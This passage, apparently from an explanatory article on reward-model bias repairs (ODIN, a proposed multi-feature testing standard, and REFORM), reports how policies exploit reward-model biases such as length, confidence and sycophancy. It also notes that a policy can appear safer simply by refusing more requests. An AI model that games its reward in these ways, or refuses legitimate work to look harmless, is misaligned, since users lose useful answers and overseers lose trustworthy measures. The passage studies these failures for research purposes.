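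That figure combines answers to different prompts, as the correlation loss in *ODIN* does. After the repair, the four leading reward models in the test tended to score shorter answers to the same prompt higher, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. On GSM8K, all five repaired reward models tended to score longer answers to the same problem higher, and best-of-n accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one of them. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell for two reward models and rose for two others.

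Computing the correlation between score and length within each prompt would have revealed the new preferences without any policy training. Developers can do this by subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before comparing answers. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a preference among answers to the same prompt is only a warning sign, and developers still need the selected answers to find out whether quality has fallen.

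The other method comes from a paper by Fein and colleagues, which shares several authors with this one. It finds a direction in the reward model's internal signals that tracks the bias, then removes that direction. Quality still improved with four of the five reward models, so removing a single bias can work when the reward model is used to select responses.

Of the 30 papers in Lamparth and colleagues' survey, five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the new best-of-n tests. Another 12 tested a policy and reported that quality improved, but didn't track a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of a policy's answers. None of the 30 measured a policy's confidence, the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment.

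This shows that the field hasn't checked its repairs properly, but the repairs in all 12 papers with better policies may still have worked. *ODIN*, for example, gives considerable evidence for its repair without meeting the standard. It trained policies with two algorithms, had people compare the answers at matched lengths, and ran benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. However, it used a single starting policy and tracked only one surface feature, length.

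#### The proposed standard

Lamparth and colleagues propose testing repairs under best-of-n sampling or policy training while tracking several features. Developers would run the test with both the original and the repaired reward model, using starting policies from at least two model families, and report the spread of the reward scores each time. They would then compare the answers' average quality, length, confidence and sycophancy.

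A companion theorem shows that these averages are enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcomes are defined by changes in the same averages. The theorem assumes that true quality is known, but in practice developers have to measure it. This is harder for advice about a career change than for TriviaQA, where answers can be marked right or wrong.

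Meeting the standard doesn't guarantee that nothing else has changed, because developers measure only the features on their list. An average can also hide a change. If a policy becomes overconfident on medical questions and too hesitant on legal ones, its average confidence may stay the same. A feature that seems harmless can also matter to users, as OpenAI learned from its models' mentions of goblins, which nobody was counting.

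Following the recommendation would still take little extra work for a repair like Zhang and colleagues'. They had already run best-of-n with their biased reward models, so they could have rerun it with the two-head model and counted the features of the winning answers. Training a few policies takes more work, but best-of-n alone would catch many failures.

The case for requiring all this rests partly on theory, because the main training demonstration used one 3-billion-parameter policy, one reward model and one kind of penalty. With four seeds, the results are unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't show how larger models would behave. A larger policy might shorten its answers without losing accuracy. The best-of-n tests cover more reward models, but they don't measure confidence or sycophancy, so they can't distinguish substitution from overcorrection.

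### Searching for answers that the reward model misjudges

All of the repairs above require someone to identify the bias first. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, propose REFORM, which uses the reward model's own scores to find its mistakes and then adds those mistakes to the training data.

To find good answers that score too low, REFORM starts with a policy that already writes acceptable answers. At each step it takes the most probable next tokens and picks the one that does best on this measure:

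score to minimize = reward of the answer so far − α × log(probability of the token)

The reward term steers the answer toward a low score, and the probability term keeps it fluent. The paper's formula has a plus sign between the two terms, which would favour improbable tokens, but its description implies a minus. To find bad answers that score too high, the method uses a policy trained on flipped preferences, which tends to write bad answers, and steers it toward a high score.

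The researchers ran this search on the 5 percent of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, because earlier work had suggested that such pairs influence training most. They kept a new answer only if it reversed the ranking. A low-scoring good answer, for example, had to score below the rejected answer in its pair. They then added the new pairs to the training data with the intended labels, enlarging it by about 10 percent, and retrained the reward model from scratch.

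The method assumes that answers written by a good policy are good. When the reward model gives such an answer a low score, the low score may be correct. Pathmanathan and Huang used GPT-4 and Gemini to check how often the generated answers belonged to the intended class, and they suggest that people could label the answers in practice.

REFORM was tested on two safety datasets, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and BeaverTails, mainly with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. A language model altered the test answers in four ways: adding unnecessary length, capitalizing harmful words, repeating harmful phrases, and misspelling harmful words. On average, these changes reduced the retrained reward models' accuracy less than that of ordinary ones, although the retrained models did slightly worse when harmful words were capitalized. On unaltered answers, accuracy fell from 63.28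 to 62.69 percent on Anthropic's data and from 68.75 to 67.01 percent on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs in each dataset, the drops amount to about three and nine pairs, too few to show a real loss.

REFORM comes closer to the proposed standard than most repairs because its developers also tested policies. They used the original and retrained reward models for best-of-16, PPO and DPO, and had Gemini rate how harmful the answers were. The retrained models gave equal or slightly better results with all three methods. Readability hardly changed. Answers became slightly less varied under DPO, while under PPO they became slightly more varied in wording but slightly less varied in meaning.

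These tests don't rule out substitution. The main results don't include changes in length, confidence or sycophancy. Harmfulness is also an incomplete measure of quality, because a policy can lower it by refusing more requests. If REFORM made the reward model score refusals higher, the policies would look safer even as they became less useful. Counting refusals, words and expressions of doubt in the answers already generated would test for substitution without another training run.

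REFORM might also reduce format bias, although Pathmanathan and Huang didn't test this. If a reward model undervalues plain text, a search for good answers with low scores should find plain ones, and retraining would teach the model to score them higher. The search would need a policy that writes both plain and formatted answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct would be a reasonable first choice because it uses bold text in a little under half of its answers.
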